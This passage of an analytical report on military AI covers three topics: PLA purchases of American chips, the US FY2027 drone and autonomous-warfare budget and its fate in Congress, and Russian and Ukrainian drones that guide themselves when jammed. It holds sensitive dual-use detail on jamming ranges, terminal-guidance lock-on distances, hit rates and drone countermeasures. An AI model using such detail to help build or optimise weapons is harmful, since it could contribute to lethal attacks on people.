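The PLA seeks American chips. In July 2024 a request sought ten million core-hours on a supercomputer (a core-hour is one processor core running for one hour) from a supplier able to provide Nvidia's V100 or A100. In May 2025 a military laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100s, which the United States restricts, to use with DeepSeek and Alibaba models in modeling how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors. In July 2025 a request specified a server with Nvidia H20s for simulation. McFaul and Bresnick count hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026.

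Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia for most of that period, argued that the PLA could not rely on American chips for security reasons and did not need them. The tenders contradict the claim that the PLA has no use for them, but not his whole argument. Many of the documents require Chinese technology, and McFaul and Bresnick concede that they cannot tell how much American hardware the PLA uses. The quantities they quote are also modest. Sixteen H100s have about 2 per cent of the computing power that the new rule lets a Chinese customer rent without a licence. Export controls may prevent a laboratory from assembling 100,000 chips, but they are unlikely to stop a determined buyer from obtaining so few.

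How much the export controls restrain the PLA therefore depends mainly on whether they keep Chinese companies from training better models. Even if they do, the effect would come late, because DeepSeek has already published its models and the PLA can copy them as often as it likes. Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training one, and Chinese military researchers report running DeepSeek on Huawei's chips. Some Chinese laboratories have also reportedly improved their models by training them on the answers of American ones, a method known as distillation, which limits on chip exports do not prevent.

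Critics of the controls go further and say that they help China in the long run by giving Chinese chipmakers customers that Nvidia would otherwise win. Huang made this case to the Trump administration for months. Kessler similarly defended the H200 licences by saying that controlled sales would strengthen American technology. There is evidence that Chinese chipmakers are gaining customers. DeepSeek and Alibaba have promised to run more of their models on Chinese chips, and the laboratory Zhipu reportedly also trains models on Huawei's.

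The claim that selling American chips would slow the development of Chinese substitutes was partly tested in 2026, and the results did not support it. Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, but Beijing restricted imports even though Chinese companies were short of computing power. Jacob Feldgoise, a CSET researcher, said that China had largely refused delivery even before Nvidia stopped shipping, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). If the Chinese government will protect its chipmakers whether or not American chips are for sale, relaxing the controls does little to delay Chinese substitutes.

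Defenders of Huang's view can reply that the damage came earlier, when the sudden cut-off of 2022 taught Beijing never again to depend on a supplier that Washington could block, and that no later offer could undo that lesson. China's ambition to make its own chips is older than the controls, but the controls surely made it more urgent. It is hard to say how much more, because nobody can observe how the Chinese chip industry would have developed without them.

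## The United States: the $54.6 billion request for autonomous weapons

The United States publishes its total, unlike China, whose tenders show only thousands of small purchases. For fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, the Pentagon asked Congress for $54.6 billion for the office that develops its autonomous weapons. The office had received $225.9 million the year before. By early December Congress had not passed a defence budget, and the White House had almost given up on the special bill that was meant to provide 98 per cent of the money.

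### Replicator and the office that replaced it

Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced Replicator in August 2023. She promised it would deliver thousands of drones within 18 to 24 months to counter China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and soldiers. The Pentagon planned to spend about $1 billion on the programme over two years.

When the deadline passed in August 2025, press reports put deliveries in the hundreds. Some of the chosen models had proved unreliable, and others cost too much or took too long to build in quantity. The Pentagon also struggled to find software that could direct many drones from different manufacturers at once. Each maker's aircraft tends to come with its own control station, radio format and way of describing a target. Without common software, a headquarters with five kinds of drone needs five sets of operators, and when a drone boat finds a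 ship, a person has to relay the ship's position to an aircraft.

The Trump administration folded Replicator into a new office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. The administration put the group under Special Operations Command in 2025, according to UA.News' *Pentagon incorporates DAWG into new autonomous warfare group*. Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting comptroller, called the group a "pathfinder" that tests companies' drones and control software and tells the makers what works. Its $225.9 million budget was small, in keeping with that limited role.

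### What the money was for

The 2027 request was about 242 times as large. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* reports that $1 billion was in the ordinary annual budget and $53.6 billion in a reconciliation bill. Reconciliation lets the Senate pass certain spending by a simple majority, so the party in power doesn't need the other side's votes. Republicans had used it in 2025 to give defence about $150 billion.

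Hurst gave three reasons for putting the drones there: the Pentagon would have more time to commit the money, the increase was a one-off, and the technology was changing too fast for the usual budget cycle. But this made the whole programme depend on one bill, in an election year when Republicans risked losing a chamber of Congress.

The Defense Department's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), published under the department's secondary name, Department of War, divides the $53.6 billion as follows.

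| Part of the request | Amount | Share | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases of uncrewed systems | $16.85 billion | 31% | Drones for air, land, sea and undersea use |
| Counter-drone systems | $14.40 billion | 27% | Defences for more than 250 sites, including interceptors |
| Contested logistics | $13.53 billion | 25% | Leased sites, thousands of container platforms, commercial transport |
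| Collaborative autonomy | $4.50 billion | 8% | Software and interfaces that let systems work together |
| Force generation | $4.32 billion | 8% | Personnel, exercises, system integration and upkeep |

Much of the request would pay for things other than autonomous weapons, such as shipping containers and leased warehouses, although newspapers often apply that label to all of it. Some of the drones may be remotely steered, and the published tables do not separate them from autonomous ones. The counter-drone systems may rely heavily on software to recognise incoming aircraft, or may consist largely of guns and jammers. Only the $4.5 billion for collaborative autonomy is clearly for military AI, but that is still roughly twenty times the group's entire 2026 budget.

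The $54.6 billion overstates the request for autonomous weapons, and the same document shows that it also leaves out most of what the Pentagon wanted to spend on AI. The document separately lists $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, meaning data centres and their processors, from large sites in the United States to containers that travel with troops. That is about ten times the request for the software that makes drones cooperate. Another $2.4 billion would go to "AI-enabled deterrence", whose details are classified, and $500 million to projects such as AI-assisted intelligence reports and maintenance.

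The plan is hard to judge from outside because the Department of War booked all $53.6 billion to a single research and development line under the group's name, without saying how many drones it would buy. The same table gives quantities for ordinary weapons, such as 685 Tomahawk missiles for about $1.8 billion. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who directs force structure and resources for the Joint Staff, explained that the Pentagon did not want to settle on one design and keep buying it indefinitely. Research money lets it buy a batch, learn from it and buy something different. That is sensible for a technology that changes every few months, but it leaves Congress with no number of drones to hold the Pentagon to. Replicator's shortfall came to light because that program had a target number.

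The department also describes the $53.6 billion as a multi-year investment, so the 242-fold figure, which compares it with last year's budget, overstates the annual growth. If the group spread the money evenly over four years, it would still have about sixty times its 2026 budget each year.

In December 2025 the Army announced $1 billion for about 340,000 small drones over two years, or just under $3,000 each. At that price, the $16.85 billion for purchases would buy nearly six million drones. The real number would be far smaller because the money also covers boats, submarines and ground vehicles. The sum is still consistent with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's stated goal in October of hundreds of thousands of one-way attack drones this year and millions later.

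### One sum or two

On 14 October Hegseth told the Association of the United States Army's annual conference that the Pentagon wanted roughly $50 billion for autonomous and robotic systems. Reports differed on whether this was new money. Military Times' *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (2026) treated it as separate from the $53.6 billion, which it placed in the regular budget request. If so, the Pentagon was seeking more than $100 billion for drones.

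Hegseth's $50 billion was almost certainly the same money as the $53.6 billion, rounded down. MeriTalk (2026), a news site on government technology, reported that he placed it inside the administration's $350 billion reconciliation request. The comptroller's line-by-line table of that request includes the $53.6 billion and no other drone line of similar size. Military Times wrongly assumed that the $53.6 billion belonged to a different request. Hegseth did say that the $350 billion was a minimum, so he may have hoped for more, but no published budget document asks for a second $50 billion.

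### What Congress did with the request

Each year Congress considers a defence authorization bill, which sets policy and recommends amounts, and a defence appropriations bill, which grants the money. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026), which followed both through the summer, the House, the Senate Armed Services Committee and the House Appropriations Committee each accepted the $1 billion for the group in full. None of the three had to decide on the other $53.6 billion, because it was not in their bills.

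However, senators included a clause in their authorization bill that would limit the group's funds, and the defence secretary's travel money, until the Pentagon delivered reports that earlier laws had required. This is a modest restraint and has nothing to do with the safety of the weapons, but it shows that Congress was short of information about an office it was being asked to enlarge so much.

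The reconciliation money fared worse. The House passed a budget resolution that left room for only $60 billion of defence spending, mostly to replace munitions and pay for current conflicts, and the Senate did not act. Funding the autonomous weapons request in full would have left little of that for anything else. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reported that House appropriators called the strategy "risky and uncoordinated". Ken Calvert, the Republican who chairs their defence subcommittee, had told Air Force officials in April to put priority needs in the base budget or a supplemental bill.

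Then the Republicans lost the midterm elections. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) noted that if the reconciliation request failed, Congress would have to rewrite much of the ordinary budget to keep the request's programmes. Senate appropriators had begun to do so. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a bill summary that its Republican majority released in November, shows nearly $69 billion moving from the one-off request into annual spending. It includes $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, with an additional $3 billion of that for the group. If that comes on top of the $1 billion already requested, the group would get about $4 billion, or 7 per cent of what the Pentagon asked for.

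That would be a steep cut from the request but nearly eighteen times the group's 2026 budget, so the Senate committee can be seen as either refusing or endorsing the programme. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* objects to the one-off money on the ground that companies invest in production only when they can count on orders in later years. The committee did not argue that the drones were unnecessary or unsafe.

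In early December, a month before Democrats were due to take over both chambers, White House budget director Russell Vought conceded that reconciliation was no longer the route to the administration's $1.5 trillion total for defence. He said it would use "different vehicles" instead, according to Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path*. The government was running on a stopgap law that would expire on 11 December, Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reported. Such laws generally forbid new programmes and hold existing ones to the previous year's rate, which for the group is $225.9 million.

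By then Congress had neither granted any of the increase nor voted it down. Its committees had offered a smaller increase that would last longer if they renewed it each year.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth had meanwhile started to build an organisation to spend the money. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported his announcement at the Marine base in Quantico on 30 September. Hegseth created Project Agincourt that day, a planning effort to have the command ready by 1 October 2027, so the command itself did not yet exist, despite the article's title. The project is led by Owen West, director of the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces.

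American combatant commands, which run operations in a region or a field such as space, normally fight with equipment that the Army, Navy and Air Force have bought for them. The Autonomous Warfare Command would also have powers over buying and fielding equipment, as Special Operations Command already does. Hegseth argues that drones change too quickly for each service to run its own slow purchasing, and that somebody must make the systems work together. Replicator's trouble with software supports his point about making systems work together.

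Each service would also set up its own component of the command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). In *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig expects the planning office to stay small and the services to keep most of the money and contracts. The Senate committee's bill supports that expectation, since it spreads its drone money across the services. If the command can set standards but must ask three services to pay for them, it would have less power than Hegseth described.

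The law allows the president to create a combatant command himself if he notifies Congress within 60 days, but the Senate must confirm its four-star commander, and the special buying powers may need legislation. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports a memo that came exactly two months after the Quantico speech. According to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*, the memo's deadlines include sending proposals to Congress in December and having a candidate for the president to nominate by early January. A nomination on that schedule would reach a Senate with a Democratic majority. Support for the command in the annual authorization bill already looked weak while Republicans controlled both chambers.

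An assistant defence secretary said on 14 October that Special Operations Command was absorbing the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, to which the comptroller had assigned the $53.6 billion, into a new Task Force Autonomous Warfare. Three organisations have now held this work in a little over three years, and a fourth is planned for 2027.

### The Beijing parade and the Fury

On 3 September 2025 China held a military parade in Beijing for the eightieth anniversary of the end of the Second World War. Lorries carried large uncrewed aircraft past the stands, including types that appeared to be designed to fly alongside crewed fighters. American officials judged that their own programme for such aircraft lagged behind China's. Anduril, a California company that makes the Fury for the American programme, then started production ahead of schedule.

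The US programme began before the parade, so it was not simply a reply in an arms race. The US Air Force said in 2023 that it wanted at least 1,000 of these aircraft, which it calls collaborative combat aircraft. In April 2024 it chose Anduril and its rival General Atomics to build prototypes, and in January 2025 Anduril announced its factory in Ohio. General Atomics' prototype first flew in August 2025, days before the parade, and Anduril's Fury followed at the end of October. Nobody designs and builds a combat aircraft in eight weeks, so the parade can at most have changed the programme's pace.

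Beijing's September 2025 parade may not have prompted Anduril to start production early. The company was competing with General Atomics for the Air Force's orders, and a working production line improved its chances. It had also put its own money into a factory that earns nothing while idle. An early start would therefore have made commercial sense without the parade. But officials who think they are behind can press a supplier to move faster and remove obstacles for it, and that pressure is rarely made public. The early start is thus compatible with a race, but the evidence would be much stronger if the Air Force had changed its order, budget or test plan after the parade and cited it as the reason.

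It is also unclear which side acted first. Chinese engineers must have started on the aircraft in the parade years before 2025, and the American plans for 1,000 aircraft had been public since 2023. A Chinese planner could describe the parade as a response to the American programme, while an American planner could describe the programme as a response to China. Both accounts would be honest, because in a security dilemma each side sees its own build-up as a reaction to the other's.

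The American judgement deserves some caution, because seeing an aircraft on a lorry reveals its shape and size but not how far it flies, whether its software can keep formation with a fighter or how many China has built. Officials may have had secret intelligence on this. If they relied mostly on what they saw, they risked mistaking a prototype for a capability, an error that readers of the PLA's tenders could also make. The American programme had at least got past that stage by November 2026, since General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force chief of staff, listed teaming between the F-22 fighter and the new uncrewed aircraft among the service's recent progress.

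### Whether the drone request answers China

The evidence that the larger drone request is a response to China is mixed. Replicator was explicitly intended to offset China's advantage in numbers, but the passage in which the Department of War explains the 2027 request refers to lessons from recent conflicts and does not mention China. The war in Ukraine showed what cheap drones can do, and American forces fought Iran in 2026. The $14.4 billion for protecting sites against drones makes sense against any opponent that can buy them, including those with no AI industry.

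The size of the increase does not match any known Chinese increase either. In the PLA's public award notices, AI-related contracts rose by about a fifth between 2023 and 2024, while the American group's request rose 242-fold in one year. The two figures measure different things, and secret Chinese purchases may have grown much faster. But a state responding to its rival step by step would be unlikely to increase its request so much in one year. The increase is consistent with an administration that wanted to raise total defence spending by 44 per cent and saw drones as a good use for some of the money.

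The request can still intensify the rivalry. Chinese planners who see Washington ask for $54.6 billion for autonomous warfare have reason to expect less American restraint, and in an assurance game that expectation gives them reason to move faster. Even if Congress eventually grants only $4 billion, China may already be responding to the larger figure. Careful analysts in Beijing will know that a request is not an appropriation, but their superiors may prefer to cite the larger number.

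The Pentagon also seems to value speed in itself, whoever the opponent is. Hegseth told the October panel, "I want you to tell me which rules can be signed away." He was talking about bureaucracy that slows the adoption of new technology, some of which surely does no good. But testing requirements and the Pentagon's own directive on autonomy in weapons also slow adoption. Under the plan for collaborative autonomy, software is likewise developed and tested in parallel, and its interfaces are tested with real systems while both are still changing. This finds some faults earlier than a long programme on paper would, but it also means that the military may buy thousands of drones before anyone knows whether the software that coordinates them is safe.

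### Why money alone does not produce capability

Even if Congress had been willing to pay the full sum, there would have been other limits, first among them how fast an office can sign contracts. The Senate appropriators point out that the Pentagon had obligated (legally committed) only half of its 2025 reconciliation money almost a year after the law passed. At the same rate, the group would have had to commit nearly $27 billion of the drone money in its first year, well over a hundred times its 2026 budget, while being merged into another organisation. Hurst would answer that the slowness is partly deliberate, since money that lasts for years lets officials wait for a better product. That is a fair defence of the accounting, but it weakens the claim that the need is urgent.

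Factory capacity is another limit. In an invented example, a company can build a plant for $120 million and earn $300 on each of the 100,000 drones it makes there a year, so the plant pays for itself after four years. If the Pentagon commits to only one year of very large orders, the company has good reason to build a smaller plant or to charge enough to recover its costs at once. The appropriators mean this when they say one-off cash undercuts investment, and it is why their $3 billion, if it became a regular sum, might yield more drones per dollar than the Pentagon's larger request. At a Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) hearing in March, a senator raised the related problem of parts, saying that success would require attention to the supply chain for every component. Congress had already ordered the Pentagon to set up a working group to find out how many small drones American industry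 could make.

Deliveries so far are small compared with the plans. The Army expected tens of thousands of small drones in 2026 and hundreds of thousands by 2027. By late November it had delivered nearly 1,500 "launched effects", a more elaborate class of drone launched from aircraft or vehicles, across eleven divisions. In a Pentagon competition also called Drone Dominance, the Utah start-up Vector finished fourth in a long-range strike contest and won an order for 5,000 drones. Choosing drones by trial is a better safeguard than relying on manufacturers' claims, but a contest lasting a few weeks cannot show how a drone performs after months in damp storage or against an enemy who has learned to jam it.

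Finding and keeping trained people may be the hardest limit. Soldiers have to learn to fly, repair and plan with these machines, and keep learning as the machines change. Adam Telle, the acting Army secretary, described a warrant officer speciality meant to keep these skills in the force, since ordinary careers would move trained soldiers on to other jobs. He also wants to open Army test ranges to more companies, because developers need time on a range to find out what soldiers dislike about their products. Both measures cost little compared with a drone fleet, but they take effect slowly.

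The balance of the request looks questionable in this light. It includes $16.85 billion for hardware, nearly four times the amount for either the software that lets machines cooperate ($4.5 billion) or the people who will run them ($4.3 billion). If the software fails, as it did under Replicator, each drone would again need its own operator, and the number of trained operators would limit how many drones could fly at once, regardless of how many had been bought.

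## Russia and Ukraine: drones that aim themselves when jammed

Ukraine already makes drones in the numbers the Pentagon is planning for, with about two million built in 2024. Most need a pilot and a radio link, so jamming the link can often stop them. Russia and Ukraine have both responded by fitting drones with terminal guidance. Some of these drones are already in combat, unlike the prototypes in China's tenders, but most evidence of how well they work comes from manufacturers and Ukrainian intelligence.

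### Why pilots lose drones near the target

The most common type is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small quadcopter that a pilot usually steers into the target while watching video from its camera. One radio signal carries the pilot's commands to the drone and another carries the video back. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies, so the drone can no longer pick out the commands.

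Jamming gets stronger as the drone approaches the jammer, because radio power falls with the square of distance. If the pilot is five kilometres from the drone and a jammer of equal power is 250 metres from it, the noise arrives about 400 times as strong as the commands. Russian units put portable jammers with a reach of 200 to 300 metres around valuable equipment, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, wrote it after dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers.

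Hills and buildings also block the signal when the drone descends, and Ukraine's own jammers sometimes interfere with its drones. The signal can lag by two or three seconds. A lorry travelling at 40 kilometres an hour moves 22 to 33 metres in that time, so a pilot who aims at where it appears on the screen will miss.

When a drone loses its signal, its programming determines what it does. Some drones continue on their course, while others turn back to the last place where they had a stable signal. The Kyiv Independent's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* reports that one Ukrainian unit exploits this turning back by switching its jammer on and off, so that the drone flies back and forth until it runs out of fuel. Both armies also use drones that unreel a thin optical fibre behind them and need no radio, but the fibre adds weight and can snag or break.

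### What terminal guidance changes

With terminal guidance, the pilot still flies the drone to the area and finds the target on the video. The pilot then flips a switch, and a small onboard computer takes over. One program tracks the target from frame to frame while another flies the drone towards it. The attack then continues even if the radio link fails.

A jammer therefore has to break the link before the pilot has locked on. If the jammer has a range of 300 metres and the software can lock on from 500, the drone no longer needs its pilot by the time it is jammed. The defender can respond with a stronger jammer, and the drone's maker can respond with software that locks on from further away. CSIS reports that the distance at which Ukrainian systems recognise targets has grown from 300 metres to about one kilometre in combat and two kilometres in good conditions.

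With these drones, a person chooses the particular lorry to attack, whereas an autonomous weapon would pick it out itself. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, from June 2025, explains that such a drone memorises an image of the target and follows it but cannot tell one kind of target from another without human help.

Some products lie between the two. The Ukrainian company ZIR makes a module that detects vehicles, guns and people in a drone's video and can lock on to them from a kilometre away. Its developers next want to build a drone that finds and attacks targets in a given zone by itself. Once software can detect a target and fly to it, almost the only difference between it and an autonomous weapon is that it waits for a human command.

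Terminal guidance can limit human control even when a pilot decides to attack, because a pilot who has lost the link cannot call the attack off. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone takes 18 seconds to reach a target it locked onto from 500 metres away, and 72 seconds from two kilometres. In that time a bus may stop beside the target, or the soldiers in it may surrender.

### Ukraine's guidance modules and combat data

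Ukrainian companies sell guidance as a separate module, usually smaller than a bar of soap, that fits many kinds of drone. The Fourth Law, one of the leading makers, produces a camera and computer board for about $50 to $100. By October 2026 dozens of Ukrainian units were using its Lupynis-10-TFL-1, a drone that flies the last 500 metres by itself, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). NPR's reporters watched a pilot lock an unarmed one on to a car that an employee was driving, then let go of the stick while the drone flew itself to the car. This shows that the tracking works in a field outside Kyiv, but not how often it works against a camouflaged gun with a jammer beside it.

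It is harder to tell how common the modules are. The army began buying 10,000 drones with AI features in 2024, about 0.5% of that year's production. Valle's Norwegian article *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (June 2026) reports that pilots were still flying Ukraine's drones by hand and that neural networks steered only the last part of the flight. Claims about more advanced systems need more caution. *Harnessing Ukraine's Drone Innovations* (KSE Institute, Kyiv School of Economics, 2025) lists "swarm intelligence" among the features of drones that Ukraine already fields, but Bondar had found only small-scale experiments with swarms earlier that year. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer in Ukraine's National Guard described the state of the art more modestly as "task-level autonomy", meaning tracking, assisted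 navigation and terminal guidance.

Ukraine supports the developers through Brave1, a programme it launched in 2023 to give grants to defence start-ups and connect them with army units. A grant shows that officials thought an idea was promising, but an army order is stronger evidence of a weapon's worth, and a record of hits is stronger still.

Ukraine's more unusual asset is its combat data. Delta, the army's digital map of the battlefield, takes in tens of terabytes of video, sound and text every day. A group of volunteers, now a defence ministry team known as Avengers, began in 2022 by teaching software to recognise Russian vehicles on roadside cameras. After the Russians withdrew from the north and the front stopped moving, few vehicles drove past those cameras, and the models became much less useful. The team had to start again with drone footage, in which a tank could appear from any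 angle, in any season and at any size.

It then set common rules for labelling and built one large collection of images, with a separate set for testing. Approved companies can request footage that matches their own drone's camera and altitude, and train their software inside the ministry's system without taking the data away. The test images include tanks in different colours, in bushes and under anti-drone nets, so a model that has only learned to recognise a clean tank in the open will fail. Testing a program on images it has not seen before is a real safeguard, but it measures recognition rather than the whole attack. People still did most of the analysis of live video in 2025.

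### Russia's Lancet, Geran and V2U

An operator guides the Lancet, a Russian attack drone from the company Zala Aero, in real time, according to a finding by Ukraine's military intelligence agency, the HUR, reported in Kyiv Post. The HUR, which examines captured and downed drones, also found that Russia is trying to add autonomous targeting with Jetson modules, small computers that Nvidia sells for robots and cameras. Reports often describe the Lancet as an AI weapon, but the HUR's more cautious account is credible because the agency would gain little by playing down a Russian weapon.

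The Geran is larger and flies much further. Russia received the first Iranian Shahed drones in August 2022 and used them under the name Geran-2, according to CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran*. These early models needed no AI because they flew to fixed coordinates. The HUR later found a Jetson computer in a downed Geran-2. Experts believed it allowed target recognition and terminal guidance, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Deploys Upgraded Shahed Drones With Nvidia AI and Western Tech*, but the hardware alone doesn't show what the drone's software did.

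The evidence had improved by late 2026. The HUR has documented a system called Susanin on the jet-powered Geran-4, which navigates without satellite signals by comparing the ground below with stored images. A HUR radio specialist told The Kyiv Independent that some Gerans steer themselves to a target that a pilot has selected, even after jamming cuts the link. VietNamNet's *Nga tích hợp machine visio trên UAV Geran* cites a Ukrainian air force colonel, Yurii Cherevashenko, who gave a similar account of the Geran-4. It also reports Ukrainian figures showing that Russian launches of jet drones rose from several hundred in June 2026 to nearly 3,000 in August. The count covers all jet drones, and nobody outside Russia knows how many have machine vision. In late September a jet drone hit a railway engine in Odesa region, but the hit alone does not show whether software or a pilot steered the drone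 at the end.

The V2U is the most serious case because it may be a fully autonomous weapon. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) reports HUR's finding that the drone searches for and selects targets by itself, using a Jetson module on a Chinese circuit board. Russia reportedly flies it in groups of two to about six. In CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (April 2026), Bondar concluded that Russia had "likely" used a fully autonomous system in combat and had kept using it despite civilian casualties. A year earlier, she had written that autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield.

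"Likely" is a fair word for her conclusion, which rests on the wreckage and on the drone's behaviour in flight. Ukrainian analysts found none of the radio parts that an operator would need, which is strong evidence that nobody steered the V2U at the end. It is weaker evidence that the software chose the target, because a cruise missile can also fly to a building without an operator. The conclusion depends more on reports that V2Us picked targets independently and used visual markings to keep together. Those reports come largely from Ukrainian observers, who have an interest in presenting Russia as reckless. The observers may also have mistaken a drone that misidentified its assigned target for one that chose a new target.

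Russian makers claim still more. At a forum for drone operators in October 2025, the company Kaysant presented the Artemis-10, an FPV drone with machine vision that can wait in a launch box until someone activates it. The EurAsian Times opinion article *New Russian Drones “Reshape” Ukraine War; AI-Powered Autonomy Outmaneuvers Kiev’s Defenses* treats the drone as part of a shift towards drones that find their own targets, but its presentation at the forum is not evidence of how it performs in battle.

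### Hit rates and drones per hit

Operators told CSIS that missions with small FPV drones usually succeed only 10 to 15 per cent of the time, and that even highly skilled pilots typically reach only 30 to 50 per cent. Bondar puts the rate at 70 to 80 per cent with autonomous navigation and 10 to 20 per cent without it. The average number of drones needed per hit is one divided by the hit rate, or about seven at 15 per cent and about 1.3 at 75 per cent. The table also shows how many drones a commander must send for a 90 per cent chance of at least one hit, assuming each attempt is independent.

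| Hit rate | Average drones per hit | Drones for a 90% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|
| 15% (most pilots, no guidance) | 6.7 | 15 |
| 40% (skilled pilot, no guidance) | 2.5 | 5 |
| 75% (figure for guided drones) | 1.3 | 2 |

A jammer that stopped the first drone will probably stop the second, so fifteen unguided drones sent against a well-protected gun may all fail. Guidance is therefore more valuable against jamming than the averages suggest. Skilled pilots gain less from it, since raising their hit rate from 40 to 75 per cent saves barely more than one drone per hit.

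No published test data support the 75 per cent figure. CSIS does not say how many flights it covers, what counted as a success, or how the rate varied by target or level of jamming. Bondar describes the guided drones as not very precise. They hit within a "reasonable" distance, which usually means striking a tank or trench, but not necessarily at its weakest point. An army that counts any strike on a tank would therefore report a higher success rate than one that counts only destroyed tanks, even if their drones performed equally well.

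Part of the gap between the two rates may also come from counting different flights. The 10 to 15 per cent seems to cover whole missions, while the higher rate may cover only drones that locked on to a target. Suppose 100 drones take off and 40 crash, break down or run into jamming before the pilot sees a target. Terminal guidance cannot help those 40. If it brought 80 per cent of the others to their targets, the overall rate would be 48 per cent, or about two drones per hit. At that success rate, an overall rate of 75 per cent would require nearly every drone to reach the point of locking on. Some modules can hold a drone's course through a jammed area, which would raise the number that get that far, but probably not to nearly all.

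Manufacturers also have reason to overstate the gains. The Fourth Law's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, told NPR that AI "can make you 10,000 times more effective". Better hit rates alone could not produce that gain, because even a drone that never missed would be only about seven times as effective as one that hits 15 per cent of the time.

Yet the case for buying guidance hardly depends on the 75 per cent figure. If a drone costs $500, an invented but plausible price, and hits 15 per cent of the time, each hit costs about $3,300. If a guidance module adds $100 per drone, the army breaks even at a hit rate of 18 per cent, and at 48 per cent each hit costs $1,250. Guidance also shortens training. Bondar says it takes between 30 minutes and a day for drones with autonomous features, where manual flying used to take many hours. An army short of soldiers would want that even if the hit rate did not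 change.

If a $100 part can save thousands, it is puzzling that the 2024 order covered only half of one per cent of production. Integration may be part of the reason, because fitting ZIR's module to a new drone takes several weeks to a month, and many cheap drones need a digital camera first. The army may also have doubted the makers' figures.

### How each countermeasure led to the next purchase

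Thomas Withington, an electronic warfare analyst at the Royal United Services Institute in London, told The Kyiv Independent that every advantage in this contest is temporary. Jamming led both armies to develop machine vision software from at least mid-2023. Decoys and camouflage now mislead that software, so developers retrain it on new footage. Pilots on both sides have moved their video signals to higher frequencies, some of them above what Ukrainian equipment can jam. A Ukrainian officer said that when Russian engineers change a drone's programming or hardware, his unit can overnight lose the ability to bring it down.

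Defence then needs AI as well. More than a dozen gun turrets near Kyiv aim with computer vision. They destroy jet drones on their final approach, according to an air force reserve officer in The New Voice of Ukraine's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026). The Russians have reportedly begun training the V2U to dodge Ukrainian interceptor drones.

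An enemy can copy a captured drone's airframe within weeks, but Ukrainian makers encrypt the software, which makes it much slower to copy. This gives them a reason to invest more in code than in airframes, and makes progress on either side harder for outsiders to see.

Russia has made its drone forces a separate branch of the military, as Parfonov (2026) describes in *Russia’s Unmanned Systems Forces Become Wildcard in Moscow’s Military Modernization*. According to Ukrainian intelligence figures in Jamestown Foundation's *Russia’s Summer Push for Donbas Faces Troop Shortages and Ukrainian Innovation*, the branch had 101,000 people in early April 2026, and Russia planned to expand it to 165,500 by the end of the year. The state tends to let volunteers and small workshops experiment first, then pays to mass-produce whatever has worked at the front.

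Both sides depend on foreign electronics. CSIS examined 705 AI-related components from Russian drones and found that American companies supplied 57 per cent of the processors and 69 per cent of the memory. Chinese companies supplied less than 9 per cent of the total. These are ordinary commercial parts, which traders can resell through third countries. Export controls still have some effect. The HUR says sanctions forced the maker of Kometa, a Russian device that protects satellite navigation from jamming, to look for new suppliers. Ukraine has shortages too. The officer quoted above needed about 150 jammer components and waited ten or eleven months for twelve.

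This contest meets the test of a race better than the Chinese or American purchases do, because each side responds to specific changes by the other in the same field, often within months. Still, the two states are at war, and an army facing jamming would look for a way around it even if its opponent had no AI.

Azhnyuk told NPR that Ukraine would lose if Russia used AI to make decisions and Ukraine refused to, because machines decide in microseconds and human control takes minutes or longer. He sells these drones, but his argument has force when soldiers are defending a trench against an incoming drone. It is weaker for attacks on vehicles and soldiers, where a pilot picks the target before the fastest part of the attack begins and terminal guidance handles the rest. Removing the pilot from those attacks would mainly reduce the number of pilots needed.

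Ukraine has kept people in charge of decisions to attack, but its law doesn't require this because it has no legal definition of an autonomous weapon. Bondar attributes the absence of full autonomy in 2025 mainly to immature technology. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law has a five-step plan leading to drones that a soldier only has to launch and send to a point on the map. Russia's V2U drone suggests that people may stop making the decision to attack once the technology is good enough, if radio links remain unreliable.

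### How the lessons spread

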